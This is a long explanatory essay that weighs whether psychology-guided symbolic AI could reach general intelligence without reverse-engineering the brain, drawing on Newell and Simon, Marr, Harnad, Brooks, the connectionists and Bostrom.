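# Can cognitive science and symbolic AI reach general intelligence without reverse-engineering the brain?

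## What the claim says and what it is compared with

Since the 1950s, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have held that psychology's account of how people think, combined with the classical AI methods of logic, search and rules, is enough to build a machine with human-level intelligence without first working out how the brain does it. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) described a program that discovered proofs for theorems in logic, and compared its behavior with that of people solving problems. Like people, the program searched for possible solutions, made new candidates out of other elements and evaluated partial results. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to show that such steps break down into elementary operations on information that a mechanism can carry out.

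The view still has defenders, some stricter than others. In 2012 the AI researcher Pat Langley proposed the name "cognitive systems" for work that keeps to the original aim of reproducing the full range of human intelligence, which Langley thought mainstream AI had largely given up. *Editorial Introduction* (2017), in *AI Magazine*, quotes the proposal. Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird (2022) write in *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding* that anyone who wants to build an artificial mind has to start from a model of cognition. Their position is milder than the pure claim, because they do not rule out an entirely different approach and they draw on findings about the brain. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a more modest proposal, "psychological AI", in which programmers borrow the shortcuts people use under uncertainty. In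 an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted the spread of flu from the most recent data point alone and did better than Google's big-data algorithms.

### Three claims in one

The claim is really a bundle of three, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Symbolic methods guided by psychology could, in principle, produce general intelligence.
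2. They are likely to do so in practice.
3. Nobody needs to understand the brain first.

The best-known form of the in-principle claim is the physical symbol system hypothesis, from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976). According to this hypothesis, a machine that builds and changes structures of symbols has all the means that general intelligence requires. One can accept something like that and still doubt the forecast, and John McCarthy, a founder of AI, came close to this position. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if anyone had known how to program them, and that AI did not have to keep to methods found in living things. But he reported that only "a few people" believed that more programs of the existing kind, plus vast stores of written-down facts, would reach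 human level. Most researchers expected to need new fundamental ideas, and nobody could predict when those would come. McCarthy thought that imitating people and formalizing common sense should both succeed eventually, though progress on both seemed slow.

An analogy with flight also separates the claims. The Wright brothers' airplane did not flap its wings and could not be used to predict anything about birds, yet it showed that a few principles of aerodynamics and control are enough to fly. People usually use this example to argue that engineers can ignore biology, but Cassimatis (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, used it to criticize psychology. A science of birds could accurately predict flapping rates and mating patterns without ever discovering what keeps a bird in the air. Similarly, Cassimatis argued, a psychologist can build a model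 that matches people's reaction times and error rates without learning what makes people intelligent. If the analogy holds, it supports the claim that brain science can wait, but it weakens the forecast, because it gives no reason to think that psychology as now practiced will supply the missing principles.

The claims also depend on different evidence. One working machine would prove the in-principle claim, but no number of failed programs could refute it. The forecast has to be judged by the record of the programs people have built and by how fast competing approaches advance. Any machine that reached general intelligence without brain science would show that nobody needed to understand the brain first, even if the machine contained no symbolic AI.

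### The terms

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform nearly all the mental tasks people can do, at about human level. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays, because it can't learn a new card game, follow an argument and plan a house move as an ordinary adult can. A machine with general intelligence is called AGI, or human-level AI.

Researchers define general intelligence differently. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide these into ten equally weighted abilities, adapted from a psychological theory based on a century of mental testing. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57% on their scale, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes learning instead, arguing that children have the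 same general intelligence as adults and have simply seen less. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also takes its list of abilities from the study of human cognition, but warns that some of them may turn out not to matter in machines. Psychology thus supplies much of the standard for measuring AGI, whoever builds it, but supplying the design is a much larger job.

Cognitive science is the study of how minds perceive, remember, reason and learn, mostly from behavior and computer models. A typical finding is that people identify a letter more accurately inside a familiar word than on its own.

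Symbolic AI, or classical AI, stores knowledge as explicit, readable expressions and acts on them by logic, rules and search. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, give an example of such a rule. When the goal is the past tense of a verb, the program retrieves the verb's sounds, adds the past-tense ending, and adjusts the ending to fit the last sound. The rule turns "walk" into "walked" and would also work on a newly invented verb, but the program needs a separate entry for an irregular verb like "go".

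The word "readable" matters in that definition because every program on a digital computer manipulates symbols of some kind. In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) defines "physical symbol system" simply as a computer. If the term is read that broadly, any successful AI program would confirm the in-principle claim, so the claim would be almost empty. The claim has content only if the symbols stand for things a person could name, such as a verb or a cat.

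A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 Perceptron had no hand-written rule for "left", but it learned in 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, according to the Golden Goose Award, a US prize for federally funded research.

### Four routes to human-level AI

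Defenders of cognitive science and symbolic AI want to write the mind's fixed mechanisms, and the knowledge they operate on, as explicit programs. They see the brain as one of several devices that could run such a program.

Others start from the brain, the one system that everybody agrees has general intelligence. Some want to reverse-engineer it, which means learning how it produces intelligence in enough detail to build a machine that uses the same method. Others in this group would simulate a particular brain neuron by neuron.

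Advocates of scale train general-purpose neural networks with as much data and computing power as they can get, and expect common sense and reasoning to emerge. Their main product so far is the large language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats whether further scaling will be enough for AGI as a central point of dispute.

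Neurosymbolic AI divides work between neural networks and symbolic methods. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies the difficulty as reliably connecting the knowledge a network learns from data with knowledge represented in symbols.

### The task, the method and the parts

Followers of these routes study different things, and a distinction from vision science helps show how they differ. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) held that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

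The top level describes what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr noted that these conditions are enough to define addition mathematically.

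The middle level is the method, which consists of a way of writing numbers and a procedure for combining them. Most cash registers use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. Using Roman numerals would make the procedure far clumsier without changing the task. The bottom level is the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors. Two engineers once built a wooden Tinkertoy machine that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe by the standard method.

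Marr described the levels as coupled, "but only loosely", and much of the case for leaving the brain until later depends on this. If many kinds of parts can carry out the same method, someone might find the method without first examining the parts. In a small example from Marr's own work, experiments on what people see, without recordings from neurons, convinced him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first procedure for judging depth from two eyes. Different methods fail in different ways under difficult conditions, so researchers can use behavior to distinguish them. But this was one narrow visual skill, and even loosely coupled levels affect each other. Connections are easy to add in a brain, where they grow in three dimensions, and harder to add on a chip. The brain's wiring therefore favors methods that do many things at once, which programmers of conventional computers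 have less reason to try.

| Route | What its followers mainly study | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science and symbolic AI | The task and the method, through behavior | People write it down |
| Reverse-engineering the brain | The physical parts, as clues to the method | The brain |
| Whole brain emulation | The physical parts | The copy contains it, understood or not |
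| Learning at large scale | The task, as a training goal | Training finds it |
| Neurosymbolic AI | The task and the method | People write some of it, training finds the rest |

People who build AI through learning at scale choose the training goal, which for a language model is chiefly to predict the next word or piece of a word, and they know the hardware thoroughly. They do not know the method the trained system uses to achieve that goal on that hardware. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly contrasts language models with the brain on the grounds that their hardware is well understood, though the procedure behind their decisions is hard to recover from the billions of numbers adjusted in training.

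*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends studying these models as psychologists study people. One of its examples predicts a model's behavior from the task it was trained on. A system that learned by predicting text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where that ought to make no difference. GPT-4, a 2023 model, fit this prediction when researchers asked it to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. Here cognitive science helps explain an existing machine, but this is no evidence that it could have designed one.

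### How much brain?

"Without reverse-engineering the brain" can mean several things, because a machine can owe more or less to the brain.

Whole brain emulation borrows the most from the brain, because it copies one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how it would work in The Conversation in 2014. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them under microscopes, and software would trace the connections between the neurons. A large computer would then run the resulting map, together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom thought this would take very advanced technology but no deep new theory. An emulation could work without anyone understanding why, so even if it reached general intelligence before symbolic AI did, that would not show that anyone has to understand the brain.

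A second possibility is to borrow the brain's algorithms. Researchers would learn enough of the brain's basic principles to program them, without copying its biological detail. Bostrom called the result "neuromorphic AI". This is reverse-engineering in the proper sense, and the claim is that general intelligence doesn't require it.

Taking loose inspiration from the brain requires much less than reverse-engineering it. An engineer borrows from biology the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections, then changes everything else to suit the computer. *Creating Intelligence* describes today's deep neural networks (networks with many layers) as having moved increasingly far from biological constraints. Few supporters of symbolic AI need to deny that such inspiration can be useful.

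### The psychologists who revived neural networks

Historically, there is no clean division between cognitive science and symbolic AI on one side and neural networks and the brain on the other. Rogers and McClelland recall that from the late 1950s through the 1970s, most cognitive psychologists pictured the mind as a symbol-processing program. They considered neurons "essentially irrelevant", just as someone can understand a computer program without knowing any electronics. By the late 1970s, some of them had found that such programs missed basic facts about human thought.

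One problem was the finding that people use a word to help identify its letters. A program cannot do this if it must identify all the letters before it looks for a word. Grammar raised a similar problem. In "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", readers assume that the birdwatcher has the binoculars. They assume the same in "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", because they know that birds do not use binoculars. A parser that looks only at grammatical form cannot get both sentences right.

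David Rumelhart, a mathematical psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, had built symbolic models before turning away from them. James McClelland, an experimental psychologist, joined the department in 1974, and the two found that they were both trying to model the effects of context on perception. Geoffrey Hinton arrived as a visiting scholar in 1978, with a doctorate in AI and, according to the Association for Psychological Science, training in experimental psychology. The group's two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* appeared in 1986. That year Rumelhart, Hinton and the mathematician Ronald Williams also published their account of backpropagation, a procedure that compares a network's output with the right answer, traces the error back through the layers and adjusts each connection to reduce it. Backpropagation can train many layers of connections, whereas Rosenblatt's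 machine could train only one. According to the Golden Goose Award's history, the same idea is central to today's AI systems.

These psychologists tried to explain human thinking, largely from behavior, so their work is cognitive science by any ordinary definition. They also based the units in their networks on a simplified picture of the neuron. Stanford University has related the resulting networks to both the brain and the mind. Its podcast *The Emergent Mind* traces language models to networks that scientists first developed to study the brain. The interview *New book sheds light on intelligence in humans and machines* describes the networks behind AI's successes as very much like those that researchers use to model human minds.

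The verdict on the whole record depends on how one classifies neural networks. Nilsson listed them under attempts to imitate the brain. Under that classification, every success of a language model counts for the brain-based route and against the claim that brain science can wait. If neural networks belong to cognitive science, psychology deserves much of the credit and symbolic AI very little. If they are a separate route, their success suggests that engineers can get far without either reverse-engineering the brain or using symbolic AI. In their survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. The survey listed neural networks, cognitive science, logic-based systems, algorithms from neuroscience and whole brain emulation as separate options, and let people choose as many as they liked.

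## The case for cognitive science and symbolic AI

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued for this route as both psychologists and computer scientists. They built programs to find out whether symbols are enough for intelligence, and studied people to find out whether human intelligence already works that way. They offered the connection between symbols and intelligence as an empirical hypothesis, admitting that they knew of no purely logical proof of it, and compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease. A doctor who accepts germ theory knows what kind of cause to look for, even though some diseases do not come from germs.

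### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that can create, change, copy and destroy expressions, which are structures made of symbols. The symbols are physical patterns.

Two further properties, designation and interpretation, make these patterns more than marks. An expression *designates* an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The machine can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process the machine can carry out. In a bank's computer, an account number designates the account it gives access to, and the computer interprets a stored instruction when it follows the instruction to add interest. Newell and Simon also required that a symbol be able to designate anything, that expressions last until something changes them, and that the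 machine have room for practically any number of expressions.

According to their hypothesis, a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". "Sufficient" means that any such system of adequate size could show general intelligence if organized in the right way. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By general intelligence they meant behavior with the scope of human action that suits the system's goals and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

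An engineer who only wants to build an intelligent machine doesn't need the necessity claim. If a neural network reached general intelligence and nobody could find symbol structures of this kind inside it, the claim would be false, but a symbolic program might still be able to reach general intelligence too. The appeal to psychology does need part of the claim, because it assumes that people are symbol systems. If they are not, studying human thought is a poor way to discover a symbolic program. Newell acknowledged in *Physical symbol systems* (1980) that this was an open question, because it is a further hypothesis that symbols in the technical sense include the ones people use every day.

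Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a single universal machine can do the work of any number of special ones. In a passage that Nilsson quotes, Turing concluded that the "office work" of programming one machine replaces the engineering problem of building different ones. So if the brain computes, a computer can in principle do whatever the brain does. This argument for sufficiency supports a simulation of every neuron just as much as a program made of logic and rules. Newell and Simon said that their hypothesis went well beyond it, because it was a claim about how an intelligent machine is organized. They therefore needed evidence from actual programs and people.

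### The argument in steps

Their reasoning from psychology to AI can be set out as follows:

1. Thinking consists of processing information.
2. Different physical devices can carry out the same information process.
3. What people do and say while they solve problems reveals the processes they use.
4. A programmer can write a program for any process that someone has described precisely enough.
5. Therefore, programmers can reproduce human thinking in a computer by way of psychology, without first examining the brain.

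In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) defended the claims about information and hardware together. They described a problem solver as a set of memories holding symbols, a stock of elementary operations, and exact rules for combining them into programs. A known physical mechanism had to be able to perform each operation, but researchers did not need to have found that mechanism in the brain. At this level, they wrote, problem solving has "nothing specifically 'neural' about it". Philosophers call this idea, that different physical systems can carry out the same process, multiple realizability. Marr's cash register and child with a pencil are an example.

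They also denied that they were comparing relays with synapses. In their view, a program describes a person's behavior the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit, and neither has to physically resemble what it describes. They considered how neurons carry out the program a good question, but one for a different theory.

Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of what an engineer might borrow at this level. Early AI programs often defined a concept by strict conditions, so that a thing either was a chair or was not. Psychologists had long since found that human concepts are looser. Wang argues that this looseness helps a mind with limited knowledge cope with cases nobody anticipated, which tend to break programs built on strict definitions. A programmer who understands this function can try to build flexible concepts without knowing which neurons produce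 them in people. Wang doubts, though, that copying human thinking faithfully is the best way to make a machine think, and complains that psychologists rarely separate the general principles of cognition from its human details.

The claim about what people do and say is harder to defend. Newell and his colleagues asked people to think aloud while working, which they distinguished from asking people to explain how their minds work. Muttering "now I need to get rid of that bracket" is behavior, just as circling an answer on a test is. But they conceded that researchers still have to infer the hidden process from the words. Researchers cannot check that inference by inspecting the process directly, as they can with a program.

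What people say while thinking aloud may also leave out the most important part of their thinking. Newell and Simon estimated that a chess master relies on about 50,000 stored patterns, which make good moves come to mind with little search. No master could list them, just as people can't fully explain how they recognize a face or catch a ball. Thinking aloud is good evidence about slow, deliberate reasoning, but much weaker evidence about the quick recognition that experts seem to rely on most. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based a long campaign against symbolic AI on this gap. The conclusion therefore follows for only some of the abilities that make up general intelligence, unless psychologists can uncover the rest through cleverer experiments.

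### Logic Theorist

The first substantial evidence came from Logic Theorist, the theorem-proving program in the 1958 paper. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter to prove, in order. The program proved 38 of them. About half the proofs took less than a minute each, on a computer that performed some 15,000 operations a second, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes.

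The program's proof of "p implies p" shows how it worked. It first searched for a known theorem that it could turn into this one by substituting letters or expressions, and found none. Next it searched for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", since proving A would then be enough. It found one, but A was just "p", which can be false and so has no proof. Finally it tried to chain two implications together. It already had "p implies (p or p)", so it only needed "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom.

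By working backward from the goal in this way, Logic Theorist proved some theorems in minutes. Newell and colleagues estimated that proving them by the main alternative they could devise, going through all possible proofs in turn, would take hundreds or even thousands of years.

They also reported several resemblances to human problem solving. The program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed with only the axioms. When the experimenters added one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in 15 minutes. Extra knowledge could also slow the program down. It took about 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems to explore, but only 15 when it had the axioms and one useful theorem. People also benefit from hints and waste time on familiar methods that do not fit the problem.

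In 1958, when many people found it mysterious that any mechanism could solve such problems, the program was impressive evidence that one could. It was weaker evidence about how people solve them, because Newell, Shaw and Simon had built it to prove theorems, without fitting it to human data, and the likenesses they listed were general. Almost any program that stores results and tries methods in a fixed order would benefit from hints and pursue dead ends. Newell, Shaw and Simon answered that no other theory had been worked out in enough detail to solve the problems at all, which was true at the time.

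### Means-ends analysis

Their next program, the General Problem Solver of about 1957, separated the method of solving problems from the subject matter. Its central technique was means-ends analysis. The program compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and chose an operator (a permitted action) that reduced differences of that kind. If it could not apply the operator yet, it set a subgoal of making the operator usable and worked on that subgoal in the same way.

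Newell and Simon illustrated the idea with a simple equation. A slightly harder one, 5(X + 1) = 2X + 17, also shows where subgoals come from. This equation is the starting state, and the goal is an expression of the form X = some number.

| Present state | Difference or obstacle | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(X + 1) = 2X + 17 | There is an X on the right | Subtract 2X from both sides | 5(X + 1) − 2X = 17 |
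| 5(X + 1) − 2X = 17 | There are two X terms, but one is inside a bracket, so they cannot yet be combined. Subgoal: remove the bracket | Multiply out | 5X + 5 − 2X = 17 |
| 5X + 5 − 2X = 17 | The subgoal is met, but there are still two X terms | Combine them | 3X + 5 = 17 |
| 3X + 5 = 17 | There is an unwanted 5 on the left | Subtract 5 from both sides | 3X = 12 |
| 3X = 12 | X has a 3 in front of it | Divide both sides by 3 | X = 4 |

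A program could also solve this equation by testing one number after another, but few people would call that intelligent. Here, every step keeps the equation true and removes a difference between it and the goal, so no step has to be undone.

Most problems have too many possible solutions to check them all. If a program has B choices at each step and must look D steps ahead, it faces about B^D sequences, so ten choices at each of six steps give a million. Newell and Simon's second general law, the heuristic search hypothesis, is that symbol systems solve problems by generating and modifying candidate solutions, and that their intelligence lies in using information to limit this growth. Heuristics are rules of thumb that usually help but are not guaranteed to work.

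Newell and Simon compared the General Problem Solver with people by recording volunteers as they thought aloud over logic exercises and checking the transcripts against the program's printed list of goals and attempts. In the best-known case, from 1961, both the student and the program looked for differences between the given expression and the target, and chose rules to remove them. In one mismatch, the student applied a rule to both halves of an expression and then remarked that it should have been applied only to the left half, while the program's record contained no similar reconsideration.

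It is debatable how much this proves. Many of the program's mechanisms came from studying such transcripts, and the researchers adjusted the program until it matched people better, so a good fit is weak evidence. Newell and Simon's safeguard was to extend the work to more and more tasks while keeping the same small set of elementary operations, since a theory that needs new parts for each task explains very little. This was a sensible test, and it is one reason Newell and others went on to build general programs such as Soar and ACT-R.

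### Birds and airplanes

The comparison with flight is also an argument for this route. Ford (2019) uses it against the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Ford says that imitating people has misled AI, just as feathers and flapping misled early inventors until the Wright brothers asked instead about lift, stability and how to turn in the air.

The Wright brothers took one of their main ideas about control from birds. In *How We Made the First Flight*, Orville recalled that a book about birds aroused their interest in 1899, and that they could see nothing in a bird's ability to fly that people could not build on a larger scale. In the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wilbur wrote that buzzards tipped by a gust seemed to recover by twisting their wingtips in opposite directions. He planned to use the same principle in his glider.

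Other parts came from the laboratory. In a 1919 letter published by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville wrote that the brothers' 1901 trials had shown the existing tables of air pressure to be unreliable. They built a wind tunnel and measured the forces on wings themselves, and he credited this work with making the first powered airplane possible. He added that attempts to soar like birds without a motor had not been very successful.

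In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks answers people who say that AI can ignore human intelligence by pointing out that the Wright brothers learned from birds. He accepts that a machine may not have to work much like a person, but notes that people are the only working model anyone has. He adds that airplanes still cannot take off from the ground and perch in a tree.

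The true story of the Wright brothers does not hurt the case for cognitive science, and if anything it fits Newell and Simon's program better than the popular version, in which engineers learned nothing from birds. The Wrights learned about wing-twisting by watching birds fly, without studying their muscles or nerves, which is closer to psychology than to neuroscience. Wilbur told Chanute that people could more reasonably hope to equal birds in knowledge than to equal nature's machinery.

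The analogy with flight shows only that this approach worked for one problem, though. Brooks thinks the analogy fails because general intelligence is a much bigger problem. The Wrights were missing essentially one thing, control, while in 2018 he guessed that AI researchers were missing at least a hundred things of that importance. His guess predates the spread of large language models, but the worry behind it is reasonable, since a bird's flight is a single skill that people can watch, while general intelligence is a great many skills, most of them invisible.

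### Simple parts

Brian Tomasik makes a different argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay written mostly in 2014. As a student of machine learning, Tomasik had found existing AI programs disappointing because they looked like "a bunch of hacks" or dressed-up statistics, not real intelligence. Learning cognitive science changed that view, mainly by making the brain look like an information-processing device with distinct modules and algorithms. Many of those algorithms, seen up close, seemed as "dumb" as the ones in ordinary programs, so the difference between specialized AI and a brain seemed to be one of degree. If so, general intelligence might come from doing a lot of work on specialized programs and joining the parts together in the right way.

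People often make the mistake of concluding that a program can't be intelligent because it contains only simple steps. The same reasoning would rule out intelligence in a brain made of simple steps. This comparison with the brain is a modest argument about plausibility. Tomasik put the chance of human-level AI at about 75% within roughly 300 years, assuming no major disaster. The argument also gives no special support to symbolic AI, because the simple parts might just as well be neural networks. In Tomasik's experience, machine-learning algorithms mattered less than their training data.

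This approach then depends on combining the parts. Tomasik recognized that brains do this in "dazzlingly complex" ways, and Wang gives a reason to think it may be harder than understanding each part. Separate AI programs usually rest on different assumptions, so passing data between them does not make them work together well. Wang compares the programs to tools. A tool can be made to beat bare hands at any one job, but a bundle of tools does not replace hands, which are still needed to pick up the right tool and to work when none fits. Wang would start with a general core that learns and reasons, and add specialized programs later. If Wang is right, researchers could understand many mental components individually and still be far from building a mind.

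### How symbols get their meaning

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised what he called the symbol grounding problem. If someone tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, each definition would lead only to more signs, never to anything the learner understood. A program that only links symbols to other symbols seems to be in the same position. It may store "a zebra is a striped horse" and answer questions about zebras correctly, even though nothing in it connects "horse" or "stripe" to anything outside the program. Harnad proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the senses, so that a machine could recognize horses and stripes and then build "zebra" from those symbols. He thought neural networks were a natural choice for learning to recognize such things.

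Newell and Simon's definition of designation answers the objection that a program's symbols have no connection to the world. A symbol designates something only if the machine can use it to affect that thing or respond to it, so a program that can do neither with the objects its symbols are supposed to stand for doesn't meet the definition. A robot whose symbol for a cup lets it find and lift the cup would meet it.

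This reply saves the hypothesis but does not solve the engineering problem. Newell and Simon modeled designation on list processing, a 1950s programming technique in which a stored address gives access to another list. Colleagues used to ask them where the actual data were, and found it strange that there were only symbols pointing to other symbols. This is an excellent way to organize a computer's memory, but it is also very close to Harnad's dictionary. Somebody still has to connect the symbols to cups and horses, and logic, search and rules do not obviously provide that connection.

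### Perception and action

Brooks objected in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the design of ordinary computers had shaped researchers' models of thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different. Newell and Simon's own history provides some support for this. They wrote that "the evolution of the computer itself" had led them to their idea of a symbol, and they treated a thinker with limited resources as a device that does one thing at a time, much like the computers they used.

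Brooks built robots that moved around and avoided obstacles without an internal symbolic description of their surroundings. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning a robot that senses often enough has little need to keep a description up to date. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1994) then planned a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to "think" by building on bodily experience, moving gradually toward more abstract tasks.

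These robots were a real problem for the claim that intelligence requires symbols, if moving about competently counts as intelligent. They did much less damage to the claim that symbols are sufficient for intelligence. A machine that avoids chairs without symbols suggests that symbols may be a clumsy way to do that job, but not that they couldn't do it. It also doesn't show that a machine can plan a budget or follow a legal argument without symbols. The limits of the objection are fairly clear from one of Brooks's own later tests for general intelligence, which is to design the first dialysis ward ever built, including its staffing, its corridors and what relatives will do in the waiting room. Brooks says that the planner needs no body for this, though it must understand a great deal about human life.

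His other test, a robot that cares for an elderly man at home, poses a much bigger problem for the symbolic view. The robot has to tell a used tissue from a sock on the floor, lift a frail person safely, and work out what "the red thing over there" refers to in changing light. Newell and Simon conceded in 1976 that programs with complex perception were nowhere near human level, and they suspected that part of the human advantage came from the special parallel wiring of the eye and ear. This was awkward because they had argued that the same process can run on very different hardware. In principle it still can, but human perception seems to depend so heavily on its hardware that studying the hardware might be the quickest way to learn the process. Perception is therefore the weakest point in the case for putting off brain science, unless someone finds another way to build it into a machine.

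### From possible to likely

The replies so far support, at most, the in-principle claim. Even if symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence, a generally intelligent program could take any amount of time to build and need any amount of knowledge. Newell and Simon were optimistic. They saw no limits to their approach yet, and attributed the slow pace mostly to modest resources and the labor of building each large system. Simon had even attached dates to his forecasts.

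They were confident partly because nobody had a specific rival theory of how intelligence works, and they counted this as evidence for their own. The older schools of psychology were too vague to program. This argument was fair in 1976, but it stopped being fair once researchers could train neural networks with many layers, because a trained network is as definite a mechanism as any set of rules.

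They also expected that good programs would have to work somewhat as people do. When Newell, Shaw and Simon built Logic Theorist, they firmly believed that only a program using many human processes would be practical. Chess seemed to support this, since grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches and programs that searched far more had achieved only modest results. Newell and Simon therefore thought brute-force search was much less promising for chess than a more humanlike approach. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. It succeeded through search, a classical AI method, and owed very little to the psychology of chess players. Evidence that symbolic methods work is therefore not automatically evidence that cognitive science is the way to find them.

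The most serious gap, which Newell and Simon pointed out themselves, is in finding a new way to describe a problem. One example is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A program could try arrangements almost forever. A person may notice that the missing corners have the same color, while every domino covers one square of each color, so the answer must be no. Once somebody has described the problem in terms of colors, a very simple program can finish it.

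Newell and Simon called the discovery of such new descriptions "largely unexplored territory". In Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, people chose the symbols, the permitted operations and the form of a solution before the search began. A machine with general intelligence would have to make these choices itself each time it worked on a subject its programmers had never thought about, and the hypothesis does not explain how.

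## The case for reverse-engineering the brain, and what it has delivered

Newell and Simon could not explain how a person suddenly notices that the missing corners of the chessboard are the same color, but human brains do it. People who want to reverse-engineer the brain start from the fact that it already has every ability symbolic AI still lacks.

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) describe building an intelligent machine as a search through a vast number of possible designs, of which probably very few work. They argue that engineers should look inside the human brain because it is the only existing proof that any design can work.

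By itself, this is a reason to study people, which psychologists already do. Anyone who wants to study neurons as well has to show that the brain's method is simple enough to copy, and that brain measurements reveal something about that method that behavior doesn't.

### Is the brain's method simple enough to copy?

Bostrom (1998) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that copying the brain is probably feasible. Most of the processing that sets people apart from other animals happens in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The neocortex looks much the same from one region to the next, and even from one species to another, and its regions can take over each other's functions. If each region instead had its own inborn design, refined over millions of years, copying it might be hopeless.

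The most striking evidence came from a 1988 experiment on newborn ferrets, in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues replaced the normal input to the part of the cortex that handles hearing with nerve fibers carrying signals from the eyes. That part of the cortex became sensitive to visual features. Other researchers found that people who had been blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. When a young brain suffers a large injury to the cortex, other areas can often take over the lost functions.

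Bostrom concluded that a few general principles might be enough. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. A machine would need these rules as well as a suitable starting structure, plenty of sensory input and a fast enough computer. He guessed that neuroscientists would know the principles within about fifteen years.

Bostrom acknowledged exceptions. People who lose the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no comparable abstract thought. Bostrom suspected a few simple differences explain this, but nobody knew what they were.

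The ferret experiment is good evidence that one kind of tissue can learn to process different senses, but much weaker evidence that the same tissue, with nothing added, can learn law or algebra. Bostrom's argument also complicates the case for reverse-engineering the brain. If intelligence needs only a few general principles, the brain is easier to copy, but copying it may also be less necessary, because engineers have a fair chance of finding those principles by trial and error without looking at a brain.

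### What do measurements add?

In MIT School of Science's 2018 article *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, the neuroscientist James DiCarlo compares human intelligence to a skyscraper whose floors are algorithms. People have some conscious access to the upper floors, such as logical reasoning, and these inspired AI in the 1950s. They have no conscious access to the basement, where the brain recognizes a friend or picks out one voice at a noisy party. The same lack of access made thinking aloud a poor guide to how chess masters think.

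Many different algorithms could explain the same ability, so engineers who ignore the brain will have trouble finding the right one. DiCarlo argues that measurements of the brain narrow the search. Neuroscientists found that the neurons used for vision form a series of layers, and recorded how these neurons respond to images. Researchers then built artificial networks with similar layers and responses. By 2012 computers were fast enough to train such networks on millions of pictures, and the networks soon rivaled people at several visual tasks.

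Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers the worry that the brain is too complicated to understand by separating two projects that people easily confuse. The first is to understand everything a brain does and how its cells do it, which could take centuries. The second is to understand how the brain learns, well enough to write a program that learns the same way.

Byrnes gives the example of a small cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters that produces a steady rhythm. Neuroscientists have struggled for decades to understand its very complicated mechanism, but a programmer can produce a steady rhythm with a single line of code. For the same reason, Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the complete design of a microscopic worm's nervous system. Researchers know roughly what human intelligence has to achieve, but they don't know which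 of the worm's quirks are useful and which are accidents.

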